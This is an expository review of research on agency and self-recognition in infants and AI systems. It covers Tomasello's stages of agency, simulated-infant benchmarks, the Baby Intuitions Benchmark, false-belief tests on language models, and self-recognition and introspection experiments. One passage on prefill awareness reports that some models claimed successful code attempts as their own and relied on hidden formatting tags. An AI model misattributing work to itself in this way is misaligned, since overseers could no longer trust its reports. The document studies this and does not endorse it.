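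The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) describes agency as a profile with several dimensions rather than a single dividing line: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. The look-ahead program does better than the caching program on goal-directedness and acting for reasons. But it is no more autonomous, can affect the world only through the same single lever, and plans only one step ahead.

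Dung's approach suits the devaluation test better, because a pass is then evidence about one or two dimensions and doesn't have to settle whether the program is an agent. A pass is not evidence that the goal is the program's own. In the worked example, the experimenter made the food worthless by changing a number in the program, whereas Klossek's group could only show a child the same cartoon repeatedly until she herself lost interest.

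### Tomasello's stages

The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello also thinks that agency comes in different forms, which he puts in an order. In *Agency and Cognitive Development*, Tomasello (2024) argues that learning can't fully explain how children change, because if it could, they would be able to learn anything at any age. He proposes that they also have a maturing cognitive architecture that evolved for making decisions and acting on them.

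The stages run roughly from infancy through the toddler years to the preschool years. A goal-directed agent acts, perceives the result and adjusts until it reaches its goal. An intentional agent considers alternative actions before choosing one. A self-monitoring agent, which Tomasello calls rational or metacognitive, also keeps track of its own thinking and can revise a decision it has doubts about. Over the same years, children also learn to form goals jointly with other people.

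Tomasello bases the sequence on evolution. In *The Evolution of Agency* he assigns goal-directed agency to early vertebrates, intentional agency to early mammals, rational agency to early apes and shared agency to early humans. OpenEvo's teaching page *Tomasello's Feedback Control Model for understanding the evolution of agency* adds an earlier category for animate creatures that act but are not agents.

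That first category is useful for classifying machines. The babybot repeated whatever had set off the mobile, but it had no goal to compare its results with, and the caching program is similar. A thermostat does compare the current temperature with a target. But Tomasello requires an agent to decide how best to pursue its goal, and a thermostat can't do this because it has only one response available.

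The look-ahead program partly fits the intentional stage, since it works out the result of an action before acting. An engineer could also easily imitate the self-monitoring stage. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses whichever of its two systems is currently more certain of its prediction. A program that chose between caching and looking ahead by this rule would be checking the reliability of its own predictions, but only for the lever. A preschooler can have second thoughts about almost any decision, so a machine test of this stage should include decisions that the designer didn't prepare the system for.

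Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that people who want more human-like AI should study biological agents and how they evolved. In his account, animals on the line leading to humans had a series of qualitatively different and increasingly complex architectures for agency. Humans then formed shared agencies, which they coordinate through language. If he is right, it is risky to assume that a machine that passes a test from late in the sequence also has the earlier capacities. A child who can discuss a plan has been pursuing goals since infancy, but a system built to produce language may never have gone through the earlier stages.

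### "I didn't mean to"

Self-monitoring also includes knowing which of one's movements one intended. *Intentional binding effect in children* cites a finding by Shultz and colleagues that five-year-olds can tell a knee-jerk from a voluntary leg movement. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, and the kick looks and feels to the child much like one she made on purpose.

Shultz and colleagues also found that three-year-olds can tell their mistakes from what they meant to do. This is easier because a mistake produces a result the child didn't want, so she can answer correctly by comparing the result with her wish, without having to remember that she intended anything.

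Younger children have trouble when this shortcut doesn't help. In *Children's developing understanding of differences between their own intentional action*, three- and four-year-olds either moved their own arm to produce an outcome or the experimenter moved it for them. The children correctly said whether they had made the movement. But when the experimenter had moved their arm, they found it hard to deny that they had intended the outcome, even if it was unexpected. They succeeded consistently only when they had been involved in just one of two outcomes and had to say which one they had intended.

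Detecting that one has moved is thus different from knowing what one intended, and a robot could be tested on both. Suppose that its goal is to get a ball into a net, and that it has a built-in reflex that pulls its leg away from heat:

| What happens | Did its own motors move the leg? | Did it plan the movement? | Is the ball in the net? | Did it mean to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot kicks the ball into the net | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
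| The robot kicks at the ball and hits a lamp | Yes | Yes | No | It meant to kick, but not to hit the lamp |
| Someone pushes the leg | No | No | No | No |
| The reflex jerks the leg into empty air | Yes | No | No | No |
| The reflex jerks the leg and knocks the ball into the net | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A robot that checks only its motors will wrongly report both reflex movements as intended, and one that checks only whether it reached its goal will make the same mistake with the reflex that reached the goal by luck. This lucky reflex is therefore the most informative case, and any test on children should include it too.

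An engineer could still get a perfect score by having the robot save each plan and look it up afterwards. This would be a real ability, useful for finding out why a robot broke a lamp. But the engineer would have supplied the distinction between planned and unplanned movements, which children take years to master. A better test would withhold the labels "planned" and "unplanned" and check whether the robot learns to tell the two apart.

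Children's knowledge of their own control continues to develop well after age five. *Intentional binding effect in children* describes a computer game in which players had to click Xs and avoid Os while the program sometimes distorted their control at random. Children aged eight to ten were worse than young adults at noticing these distortions. A pass mark for machines based on five-year-olds' performance would therefore be far below the adult level.

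### Exploring without instructions

In all these tests, an adult sets the goal. Children also set goals for themselves, most visibly in play. *Not Playing by the Rules* reports an experiment in which 38 children had to retrieve things such as stickers and pencils, once as a plain task and once as play. In the plain task, 82% chose a way that took little effort, while in play, 66% chose a way that took more effort than necessary.

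The same children could be efficient when efficiency was the goal, so their extra effort in play wasn't due to a lack of skill. They seem to have added a goal of their own to the one they were given. A machine that wasted effort at random would also look playful, so a test should include both play and non-play conditions and require the machine to be efficient in the non-play one.

Researchers have begun to test simulated infants on exploration. *BabyBench* (López, Marcel and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with more than 30 infant behaviours. It uses MIMo, a simulated child's body with touch, vision, balance and a sense of its own posture, at ages from birth to 24 months. The first competition covered self-touch and hand regard, in which infants of about two to three months gaze at their own hands.

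BabyBench presents both behaviours as signs of an emerging sense of self. The environments give MIMo no rewards, so entrants have to find another way to make it learn. The organisers ask for behaviour that emerges through exploration rather than from programmed movements. The competition took place at the 2025 International Conference on Development and Learning (ICDL). ICDL's *Awards and Challenges* (2025) names Lucas Yang, Daniela Corbetta and Lorenzo Jamone as the winners but doesn't give their scores.

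Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2025), in *Baby Sophia*, do report results from the BabyBench simulator. They wrote two sets of rewards, which they describe as curiosity, and trained a program on each. In the self-touch version, the program gets 5 points the first time it ever touches a body part, and another 10 the first time a particular hand touches that part. Repeated touches earn less and less:

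reward for the *c*-th touch = 0.5 × (2 / (1 + e^(0.5(*c* − 10))) − 1)

The reward is about 0.49 at *c* = 1, zero at *c* = 10 and about −0.49 at *c* = 20. The researchers call this an anti-boredom mechanism, because it pushes the program to move on. The program also gets bonuses for touching 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 different parts in one episode, and for using both hands about equally.

After eight million training steps, Baby Sophia touched 32 of 34 body parts, 28 with the left hand and 30 with the right. Episodes started from the same posture in the first half of training and from random postures in the second half. Training with only the fixed posture reduced the total to 26 parts, and training with only random postures reduced it to 24.

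For hand regard, the program first learned what its hands looked like by moving at random for 10,000 steps and looking for patches in its visual field whose motion correlated with the movement it sensed. It then earned a reward for every hand that each eye could see, up to 2 points per step when both eyes saw both hands. In the end, the left hand was visible to the two eyes 99.6% and 98.5% of the time, and the right hand 0.0% and 4.4% of the time. The program had learned to hold up one hand and wave it gently, which earns about a quarter of the maximum reward.

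Zarifis and colleagues conclude that curiosity alone can drive this kind of learning. That is at least partly true of the self-touch program, which rewards new contacts. The hand-regard program gives the same reward for the thousandth look at a hand as for the first, so it doesn't reward curiosity in any ordinary sense. Infants gaze at their hands most in the third month and have largely stopped by the fifth, when they are reaching for objects instead. Nothing in Baby Sophia's rewards would produce a similar decline.

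Self-touch in real infants also changes over time. *Patterns of spontaneous self-touch and active exploration* followed four infants from two to seven months. They touched themselves about equally often throughout, but the touches moved from the upper torso towards the outer parts of the body, and by around six months the infants were reaching across the midline. Zarifis and colleagues say their program progressed much as infants do, but their figures measure how much of the body it covered, which doesn't test the claim. The order in which it reached each part would be better evidence.

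Variety of movement is also weak evidence of self-chosen exploration. In *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (2026), researchers trained MIMo to roll over by rewarding it only for rotating its torso. It found several ways to roll, with variety resembling that of real infants, even though the researchers hadn't yet given it any curiosity, which they plan to add. The rolling MIMo is therefore a useful baseline for how much infant-like variety a single fixed reward can produce.

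Some programs come closer to setting their own goals. *Goal directed tactile exploration for body model learning through self touch* describes a simulated humanoid that learns to touch its own body through goal babbling. In goal babbling, the program starts with a target, such as a point on the skin, and tries to reach it, whereas in motor babbling it moves at random and observes where the movement leads. The program picks the next target, but its designers decided that targets are places on its skin.

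### Whose goals are they?

One objection to all these systems is that their goals belong to the designer. Zarifis and colleagues wanted a simulated infant to touch its own body, so they rewarded it for doing so. Researchers call such rewards intrinsic because the program calculates them from its own sensations, without a person judging each movement, even though the designers decided what to reward.

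The objection also applies to much more autonomous systems. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) explains that AI agency lets people give a system an end goal and leave it to find the plans and sub-goals. Such a system might choose thousands of sub-goals that nobody had thought of, all to achieve a goal that someone else chose.

The usual reply is that infants didn't choose their basic drives either. Evolution gave them hunger, a liking for faces and an interest in new things, and nobody concludes that their goals aren't their own. BabyBench's organisers allow that the development of self-touch may be genetically predetermined. Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, points out that evolution could not prepare organisms for every situation, so it produced some that pursue goals, decide how best to do so in the circumstances and monitor the results. On that account, an agent is a creature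 that inherits goals but makes most of the decisions itself.

The reply succeeds against the general claim that a goal from outside can never become one's own, since that claim would rule out human agency as well. But it doesn't show that Baby Sophia's goals are its own. An infant's inherited drives are broad, and most of what a child comes to want, such as a particular cartoon, isn't specified in her genes. Baby Sophia, however, is rewarded for the exact behaviour that the benchmark tests for. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025) stress that infants' learning is active from the beginning and depends on goal-driven actions adapted to a social world, and they criticise computational approaches that leave this out. Baby Sophia's rewards, which are points for touching body parts, reflect very little of it.

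Infants' drives also help to keep them alive, whereas nothing happens to MIMo if it never touches its feet. Some philosophers think this difference is decisive. Whether or not they are right, researchers could make the designer's contribution easier to measure by publishing the reward before the test and giving no credit for any behaviour it specifies. A program rewarded only for improving its predictions would then earn credit for touching itself, but one rewarded for self-touch would not.

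Researchers could also adapt Klossek's experiment, in which repetition lowered the value of a cartoon. Baby Sophia's anti-boredom formula already lowers the value of a repeated touch. If its designers added a model of what each action leads to, the program might pass the devaluation test without anyone editing a value by hand. The designers would still have written the boredom formula, so a more telling test would be whether the program also came to pursue, and later drop, goals for which they had written no formula.

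## Seeing goals in others

In the second half of their first year, infants start to pull cloths and push obstacles aside to get toys. At about the same age, they seem to treat other people's actions as having goals too. Because infants can't say so, psychologists infer this from how long they look.

### Looking longer at the wrong toy

In a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left and never for a bear on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, now for the bear, than when it reached right for the ball. If they had been responding to the newer movement, they would have looked longer at the reach to the right. Woodward concluded that the infants expected the hand to go for the ball wherever the ball was. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark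 for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) adds that five-month-olds had no such expectation of a mechanical claw.

In the violation-of-expectation method, the experimenter first familiarises infants with an agent's behaviour and then shows them two outcomes. The unexpected outcome looks much like the earlier behaviour but doesn't fit the agent's supposed goal, while the expected one looks different but fits. If infants look longer at the unexpected outcome, the experimenter counts that as surprise.

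The method also works with very simple agents. In 1995, Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a small circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach a big circle. Once the obstacle was gone, the infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight. Infants can recognise an agent that has no face or hands, and Beier and Carey (2013) describe them as having several redundant ways of doing so.

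Familiarisation alone can't show an observer whether a person is reaching for a toy or a place, because the toy stays in the same place throughout. Suppose the person wants either the ball or whatever is on the left, and that either aim would produce each reach with probability 0.9. After eight reaches, both explanations have a likelihood of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, so the odds between them haven't changed. An infant who expects the hand to follow the ball to a new place must have favoured objects over places before the experiment began.

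### What looking time measures

Infant researchers disagree about how to interpret these results. An infant may look longer at something because it is surprising or because it is more interesting to watch. Infants can also prefer a familiar sight that they haven't finished taking in. This preference could explain longer looking in Woodward's design, because the unexpected outcome is also the familiar-looking one.

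Even if longer looking means surprise, researchers still have to work out what the infant expected. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) lists three accounts. Infants may have a unified set of abstract concepts, such as efficiency and goal-directedness. They may understand that mental states direct what agents do, as Baillargeon and colleagues hold. Or they may learn about goals piece by piece from their own actions, as Woodward holds. All three accounts predict that infants will look longer when the hand reaches for the bear.

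The age at which infants appear to recognize others' goals also depends on how gaze is measured. The seven-month-olds who did not look ahead to another person's goal were older than Woodward's youngest infants. Infants may be able to notice that an action was odd at a younger age than they can predict what someone will do next.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Psychologists had studied these expectations with live hands, puppets and cartoons, usually one question at a time, so their results were hard to compare with each other or with a machine's. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) put the questions into one format. Each episode is a series of short silent videos of a grid world seen from above, where simple shapes serve as agents, objects and tools. The observer watches eight familiarisation videos and then an expected or unexpected outcome.

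A network watches the same videos and predicts either the next frame or the agent's next move. Its surprise at a video is its largest prediction error on any frame:

surprise = max(error₁, error₂, …, errorₙ)

The network gets a pair of videos right if its measured surprise is higher for the unexpected one, so guessing scores 50%. Measuring surprise by the largest error instead of the average can change the result. Suppose a network's errors on four frames are 0.04, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.04 for the expected video and 0.01, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.01 for the unexpected one. By the largest error, the unexpected video is more surprising (0.09 against 0.05), but by the average it is less surprising (0.03 against about 0.04). Gandhi and colleagues chose the largest error because alternatives such as the average consistently gave lower scores. A single number also doesn't show which part of the video caused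 the error, and *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes a localised version of the test for video models.

The table shows what should surprise an observer in each task, whether it surprised 11-month-olds, and how often machines chose correctly. The 2021 networks are the three that Stojnić and colleagues later compared with infants. The last two columns give results for a Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that Li and colleagues trained, and a Bayesian program that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published in 2022.

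| Task | What should surprise the observer | 11-month-olds | Networks, 2021 | Transformer, 2024 | Bayesian program, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | The objects swap places and the agent goes to the old place | Surprised | 26.3–48.3% | 73.7% | 99.7% |
| Multi-agent | The familiar agent, rather than a new one, switches objects | No clear difference | 48.2–50.3% | 50.2% | 99.2% |
| Inaccessible goal | The agent switches objects although it could still reach its usual one | No clear difference | 71.8–80.7% | 78.9% | 99.7% |
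| Efficient agent | The agent repeats a detour after the obstacle has gone | Surprised | 92.8–99.2% | 96.0% | 94.9% |
| Inefficient agent | A detour by an agent that used to be efficient, more than by one that never was | No clear difference | 50.1–73.3% | 80.4% | 96.6% |
| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key when there is no barrier to open | No clear difference | 98.8–99.7% | 97.9% | 98.8% |

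### Infants and networks compared

Stojnić and colleagues tested infants at home over Zoom. Each test video froze when the agent reached an object, and the researchers timed how long the infant kept watching. In the first experiment, 26 infants did the goal-directed task, the efficient-agent task or both. The second experiment used all six tasks with 58 infants, 32 of whom completed every task.

The infants looked longer at the unexpected outcome on the goal-directed and efficient-agent tasks in both experiments. The goal-directed result was only just significant each time (p = 0.040 and 0.049), so finding it twice is better evidence than either result alone. The infants showed no reliable difference on the other four tasks. In the multi-agent task they tended to look longer at the *expected* outcome, perhaps because a new agent appeared only in that video. Critics of looking-time measures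 worry about this kind of attention effect.

Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants expect efficiency by default, even from an agent that has always taken detours. The evidence for this is weaker than for their other findings. Infants did not look significantly longer when such an agent took another detour, and the conclusion depends on the lack of a significant difference between this task and the efficient-agent task. With about 48 infants per task, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

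The networks had trained on thousands of unsurprising background episodes. All three did well when an efficient agent had to find a direct route. But on the goal-directed task, one network predicted that the agent would return to the old place and was right only 26.3% of the time. The other two were near chance because they usually predicted that the agent would go to the closer object.

None of the networks' patterns of surprise closely matched the infants'. An imaginary observer that was never surprised came closer, with an error of 0.143 compared with 0.297 for the best network, partly because the infants showed little difference on most of the tasks.

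Later programs have scored higher than these networks. A video Transformer from 2022 scored 82.1% on the goal-directed task. The Bayesian program scored at least 94.9% on every part of the benchmark, but it received the type and position of each element directly, and its designers built in assumptions about how agents behave. The benchmark's expected answers come from earlier infant research, and infants' responses don't always match them. Real 11-month-olds showed no clear difference on four of the six tasks, so the Bayesian program's near-perfect scores don't make it infant-like.

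High scores can also come from a shortcut. Li and colleagues' Transformer scored 97.9% when there was no barrier and the agent had no use for the key. Its score fell to 21.4% in a harder version, where it had to predict that the agent would fetch the key only when a barrier blocked the object. The Transformer predicted that the barrier would fade before the agent had reached the lock. It had apparently learned how long barriers last, rather than that the key removes them.

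### Affiliation, belief and helping

Li and colleagues also extended the benchmark with eight tasks of 1,000 episodes each. Two test whether a model can tell agents from objects. During familiarisation, a shape either starts moving by itself or moves only after a rotating spinner hits it. The observer should then expect only the self-moving shape to follow its usual object to a new place. The Transformer scored 40.8% for the self-moving shape and 53.5% for the shape moved by the spinner, so it did not learn to attribute goals based on self-propelled movement.

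In the affiliation tasks, an agent approaches one of two others and is expected to copy that agent's movements later. The Transformer scored 38.6% when the copying was purely social and 50.2% when the movements could also have been a way to reach an object. In the helping and hindering tasks, it scored 60.7% when an agent was expected to approach a helper rather than a bystander, and 58.3% when the choice was between a bystander and a hinderer and the agent was expected to approach the bystander.

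The belief tasks gave the most lopsided result. One agent moves an object, and another looks for it in one of two rooms. The second agent should go to the new room if it saw the move and to the old room if it didn't. The Transformer scored 97.5% in the first case (true belief) and 2.4% in the second (false belief). It would get such scores by always predicting that the agent goes where the object is. Testing only true belief would have suggested that the Transformer understood belief when it didn't. Li and colleagues add that the Transformer may simply have failed to learn that walls block an agent's view.

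### Vision-language models

More recent studies have tested vision-language models, which take in both images and text. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) built a version of Woodward's task from icons. The correct prediction is that a girl will follow her chosen object when it moves, whereas a suitcase will repeat its earlier path. Treger and Ullman compared several current models with adults on a task of this kind and report that the models were limited in predicting what the actors would do.

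Treger and Ullman also trained two smaller networks that differed only in their input. One received the identity and position of each icon and reached about 80% accuracy with 320 training examples. The other also received a label indicating whether the actor was animate, and it reached 100%. With entirely new actors and objects, the scores were 65% and 100%. Treger and Ullman see this as evidence that an early concept of animacy helps later learning. But the correct answer depends on animacy, so the label gave the network information that an infant has to work out by looking.

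In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, to describe animations of two triangles. In some clips one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives the other, in some one chases or follows the other, and in some both drift at random. Three other language models rated each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it contained.

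For the persuading and mocking clips, the nine models averaged 2.31, compared with 4.3 for typical adults in an earlier study, and all nine scored below the adult average. For the chasing and following clips, their descriptions were much closer to those of adults. These models seem able to report simple goals but weaker at recognizing when one agent is trying to influence another's mind. Each model saw a 20-second clip as a single image made up of 16 stills, which might make mocking hard for an adult to spot too. Zhang and colleagues also did not check whether human raters would have scored these descriptions the same way.

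Neither study used the videos of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, so these results can't be added to the table. But they do show that the benchmark's 2021 networks are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

### Detecting agency and having it

A program draws the shapes in these videos. They have no goals, so an infant who expects a triangle to want something is mistaken. Passing the test shows that the observer attributes goals to things that move in certain ways, not that it has goals itself.

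Gandhi and colleagues' benchmark can't show whether a system has goals of its own, because it gives the system nothing to do. They exclude methods that need to act in the environment because infants understand these scenes with little or no interaction. A test of having goals has to let the system act. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language-model agent that has to find its own way to a goal in a grid world. The researchers change the grid without making the task harder and check whether the agent's behaviour stays the same. Both tests have grids, obstacles and goals, but a system could do well on either one and fail the other.

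### Whether one depends on the other

A pass could still be indirect evidence of agency if seeing goals in others required having goals oneself. One reason to think it does is the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff's "like me" account, on which infants recognise that other people's actions resemble their own. They know from their own reaching what it is to want a toy, so when they see someone else reach, they take that person to want something too.

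Some evidence from tool use fits this account. Stojnić and colleagues note that infants in earlier studies understood what someone was doing with a tool if the tool was familiar or they had first tried it themselves. That may be why the 11-month-olds showed no sign of understanding the benchmark's key, which none of them had used before.

Gandhi and colleagues, however, cite studies in which infants' inferences about agents went far beyond anything they had done or seen. The benchmark is an example, since no infant has steered a shape around a grid seen from above. A defender of Meltzoff could reply that an infant who crawls around a chair has done something similar enough. Meltzoff's account will be hard to test unless it specifies how similar an experience must be.

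Butz and colleagues claim that "the self cannot develop in isolation". They base this on the order in which children come to distinguish themselves from others, attribute intentions to other agents (from seven to twelve months) and understand that people can hold different beliefs. They suggest that a robot could predict other agents by running its predictions under different assumptions about what those agents know and want.

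This is a reasonable plan for building a robot, but the evidence doesn't establish the claim. All these children grew up among people, so the order in which their abilities appear can't show how they would have developed alone. The proposed robot also acquires body ownership and agency first and social understanding later. That would make seeing goals in others depend on having a self, as Meltzoff proposes, not the reverse.

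A machine can pass tests of seeing goals in others without any experience of acting. A network trained only to predict the next frame of films about people would pass Woodward's test if it learned that hands follow objects, even though it had never moved anything or had any use for a toy. The 2021 network that predicted video frames was right 99.2% of the time about efficient paths. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) makes a similar case for learning about physical objects by watching alone.

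The Bayesian approach comes closer to supporting a link between recognizing goals and having them. To infer an agent's goal, a Bayesian program typically assumes that the agent is planning and calculates which goal would make its movements sensible. An engineer could use the same planning method to control a robot. But the method only finds ways to reach a goal, so the robot would do nothing until someone gave it one.

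Researchers could test whether acting helps a system see goals in others by letting one copy of the system use a key and showing another copy the same number of key uses on video. If the first copy then predicted other agents' use of keys better than the second, it would have learned something from acting that the second did not learn from watching.

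## Tests put to language models

Tests that use mobiles, mirrors or rubber hands are of little use for a system without a body. Language models such as GPT-5 and Claude work mainly with text, so researchers test them by asking questions. Psychologists can do this with children only from the age of about three, when they have already spent years reaching for things, playing and watching people. A language model can answer the same questions without that experience.

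*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes two stages in which a language model learns. In pretraining, it learns to predict how existing texts continue. Its predictions never change those texts, so it is like an infant watching a mobile it can't move. In post-training, developers train it to answer as one character, the Assistant. Once the model is in use, every word it produces becomes part of the input for the next one, which is the closest thing it has to a sensorimotor contingency.

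A language model's training text may also include the story used in a test, the right answer and decades of discussion, whereas a four-year-old usually hears the story for the first time. This is called training-data contamination, and it means the model's correct answer may come from memory.

### Where will Sally look for her marble?

Wimmer and Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished Sally's belief from the facts. Children start to do this reliably at about four.

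*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) cites two requirements for such a task. The belief has to differ from the test-taker's own, and no easier process should be able to produce the right answer. The story meets the first requirement by design, but whether it meets the second depends on the test-taker.

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could solve theory-of-mind tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman describes the method in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). Kosinski gave the model a story followed by an unfinished sentence, then read off the probability of each possible next word. In one story, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability when the sentence was about what Sam believes is in the bag,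 and "popcorn" a 100% probability when it was about what she sees when she opens it.

Ullman made small changes to these stories that should have changed the answer:

| Story | What the character should think | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate" (original) | Chocolate | Chocolate (99%) |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam can't read | No reason to think chocolate | Chocolate (98%) |
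| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| Mark moves John's cat from basket to box while John is out (original) | Basket | Basket (98%) |
| The containers are transparent | The new container | The old container (94%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket (99%) |

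A simple program that always named whatever was on the label, or the first place the cat had been, would give the same answers as GPT-3.5, passing both original stories and failing every altered one. This doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 used such a rule, but the original stories couldn't exclude it.

GPT-3.5 still made errors on the transparent containers when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room. Without that addition, the errors might be defensible, because the story says that John doesn't know what happened while he was out. The answers also depended on trivial details. In the transparent bag story, GPT-3.5 correctly answered "popcorn" when completing a sentence about what Sam loves eating, but answered "chocolate" when there was a double space earlier in the story.

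Kosinski argues that psychologists must either accept that such models can reason about mental states or re-examine the tests they use on people. Ullman rejects this choice because he thinks it is reasonable to consider how a system probably reaches its answers as well as the answers. He also thinks that one revealing failure can outweigh many passes. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right but can't work out 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the easy ones.

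Kosinski's 2024 study used 40 new stories to guard against memorisation. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). A model can't recall the exact text of a new story, but it may still have learned from older ones how such plots usually end.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 models, sums up the earlier research. Language models respond to what a character knows, but less reliably than people, and small changes to a story lead them to make mistakes. Newer models do better. De Haan and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. Because Ullman's stories might by then have been in the training data, the researchers wrote a new one for each of his kinds of change.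 The reasoning models handled changes in wording and content better. The researchers attribute this to a more reliable search for the right answer, and doubt that the models have a fundamentally new way of reasoning about minds.

GPT-3.5's failures therefore no longer describe what language models can do. Ullman's question about how a system gets its answers still applies, and *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tries to address it with stories designed so that a model can't solve them by copying a word, choosing the most recent location or recognising a standard plot.

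### Making Sally wrong

In all these studies, the model only answers questions. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) instead gave a model a list of beliefs that the characters should end up with. The model had to produce these beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. To make Sally wrong about the marble, it could let her see the marble in the basket, send her out and then move the marble. There were 120 goals, each in five settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, for 600 tasks in all. Forty people attempted 15 tasks each.

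GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants, though its results varied more from setting to setting. Both people and models found it harder to create false beliefs than true ones. The comparison is rough because the human participants used a click-and-drag display instead of text, and the researchers had screened out anyone who failed two simple practice tasks.

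The researchers also gave the models ordinary questions about matching stories. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of creating a set of false beliefs were about an eighth of the odds of answering all the questions correctly. GPT-5 did about equally well on both tasks. A model that can say where Sally will look may not be able to use that knowledge, which is a good reason to include action in the test.

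A program could still pass this test without any general understanding of people. The framework behind the test already records what each character has seen and believes. An engineer could combine that record with a search through the possible moves, and the resulting program would probably succeed nearly every time. Like the tests with grids and triangles, this one measures understanding of others rather than the system's own agency.

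### Recognising one's own words

The nearest equivalent of the mark test for a language model is recognising text it wrote. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) proposed a textual mirror test in which a chatbot has to notice that it is talking to itself. The paper warns that a developer could defeat the purpose of the test by letting the program look up its own memory address, and compares this to implanting a mirror-recognition chip in a monkey's brain.

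The results so far are mixed. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues in which several models could recognise their own summaries without special training. In a later study, a small Llama model recognised its own text after post-training, but the version without post-training did poorly.

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) follows the example of the mirror test by asking models to pick out their own answer to a question from a set. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that this study found no consistent self-recognition, because the models chose the answer that seemed best. *Know Thyself?* (2025) compared ten models, and most scored below 90% when asked whether they had written a text. A program that always answered "no" would score 90% if each model wrote a tenth of the texts. When asked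 to name the author, the models did little better than chance.

A model that recognises its own text may be relying on familiarity. Researchers measure this by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tested whether low perplexity alone could identify a model's own summaries. For Llama models, it didn't consistently beat chance when calculated without the original prompt. For one Ministral model, human-written summaries tended to have lower perplexity than its own. Low perplexity can't explain every success, but a model might still recognise its style.

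Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for signs of self-recognition without asking the models anything. They had five models process answers to the same 20 prompts and measured how uncertain each model was about the next word. Every model was least uncertain on its own answers. The difference was largest in the biggest models and almost absent in the smallest. A Llama model without post-training didn't show it.

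As in the comparator model, a language model predicts the next word, and an internal signal tracks how surprising the word turns out to be. When researchers artificially raised this signal, the model's predictions became less certain. The weakness is the same as in the robots. If another system happened to write exactly the words the model predicted, they would match just as well.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, provide the clearest evidence about style. They inserted text into a model's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had written it. The conversations were about harmless preferences, such as independent or blockbuster video games. When the insertions went against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preference, it identified 9% to 35% of them, depending on the method of insertion. It never disowned text the researchers had left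 unchanged. Writing style was the main factor in whether a model flagged an insertion. Models often returned to their usual preference without flagging anything, and whether they returned depended mainly on which preference the insertion expressed.

The models also used clues unrelated to authorship. In some transcripts, Opus 4.5 referred to hidden formatting tags left by the testing software, and removing the tags changed the results substantially. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim a programming attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Three-year-olds can use the same shortcut to spot their own mistakes. A test of self-recognition should therefore include the system's own failures and other systems' successes.

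### Did the model mean to say it?

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced a set of experiments by its researcher Jack Lindsey. One of them is close to asking a child whether she meant to move her leg:

1. The model reads a sentence and has to say what word comes to mind.
2. The experimenter replaces its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
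3. The experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

Models typically answer, correctly, that it was an accident, but this isn't good evidence that they know what they intended. Anyone with the transcript, including the model, could read the sentence, work out what the model would have said and notice that "bread" doesn't fit.

Lindsey wanted to know whether the model also consults the state it was in before the word appeared, so he changed that state. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers called activations. To isolate the part that represents bread, he recorded the activations just before the model answered a request about bread and subtracted the average for other words:

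bread vector = activations for "Tell me about bread" − average activations for other words

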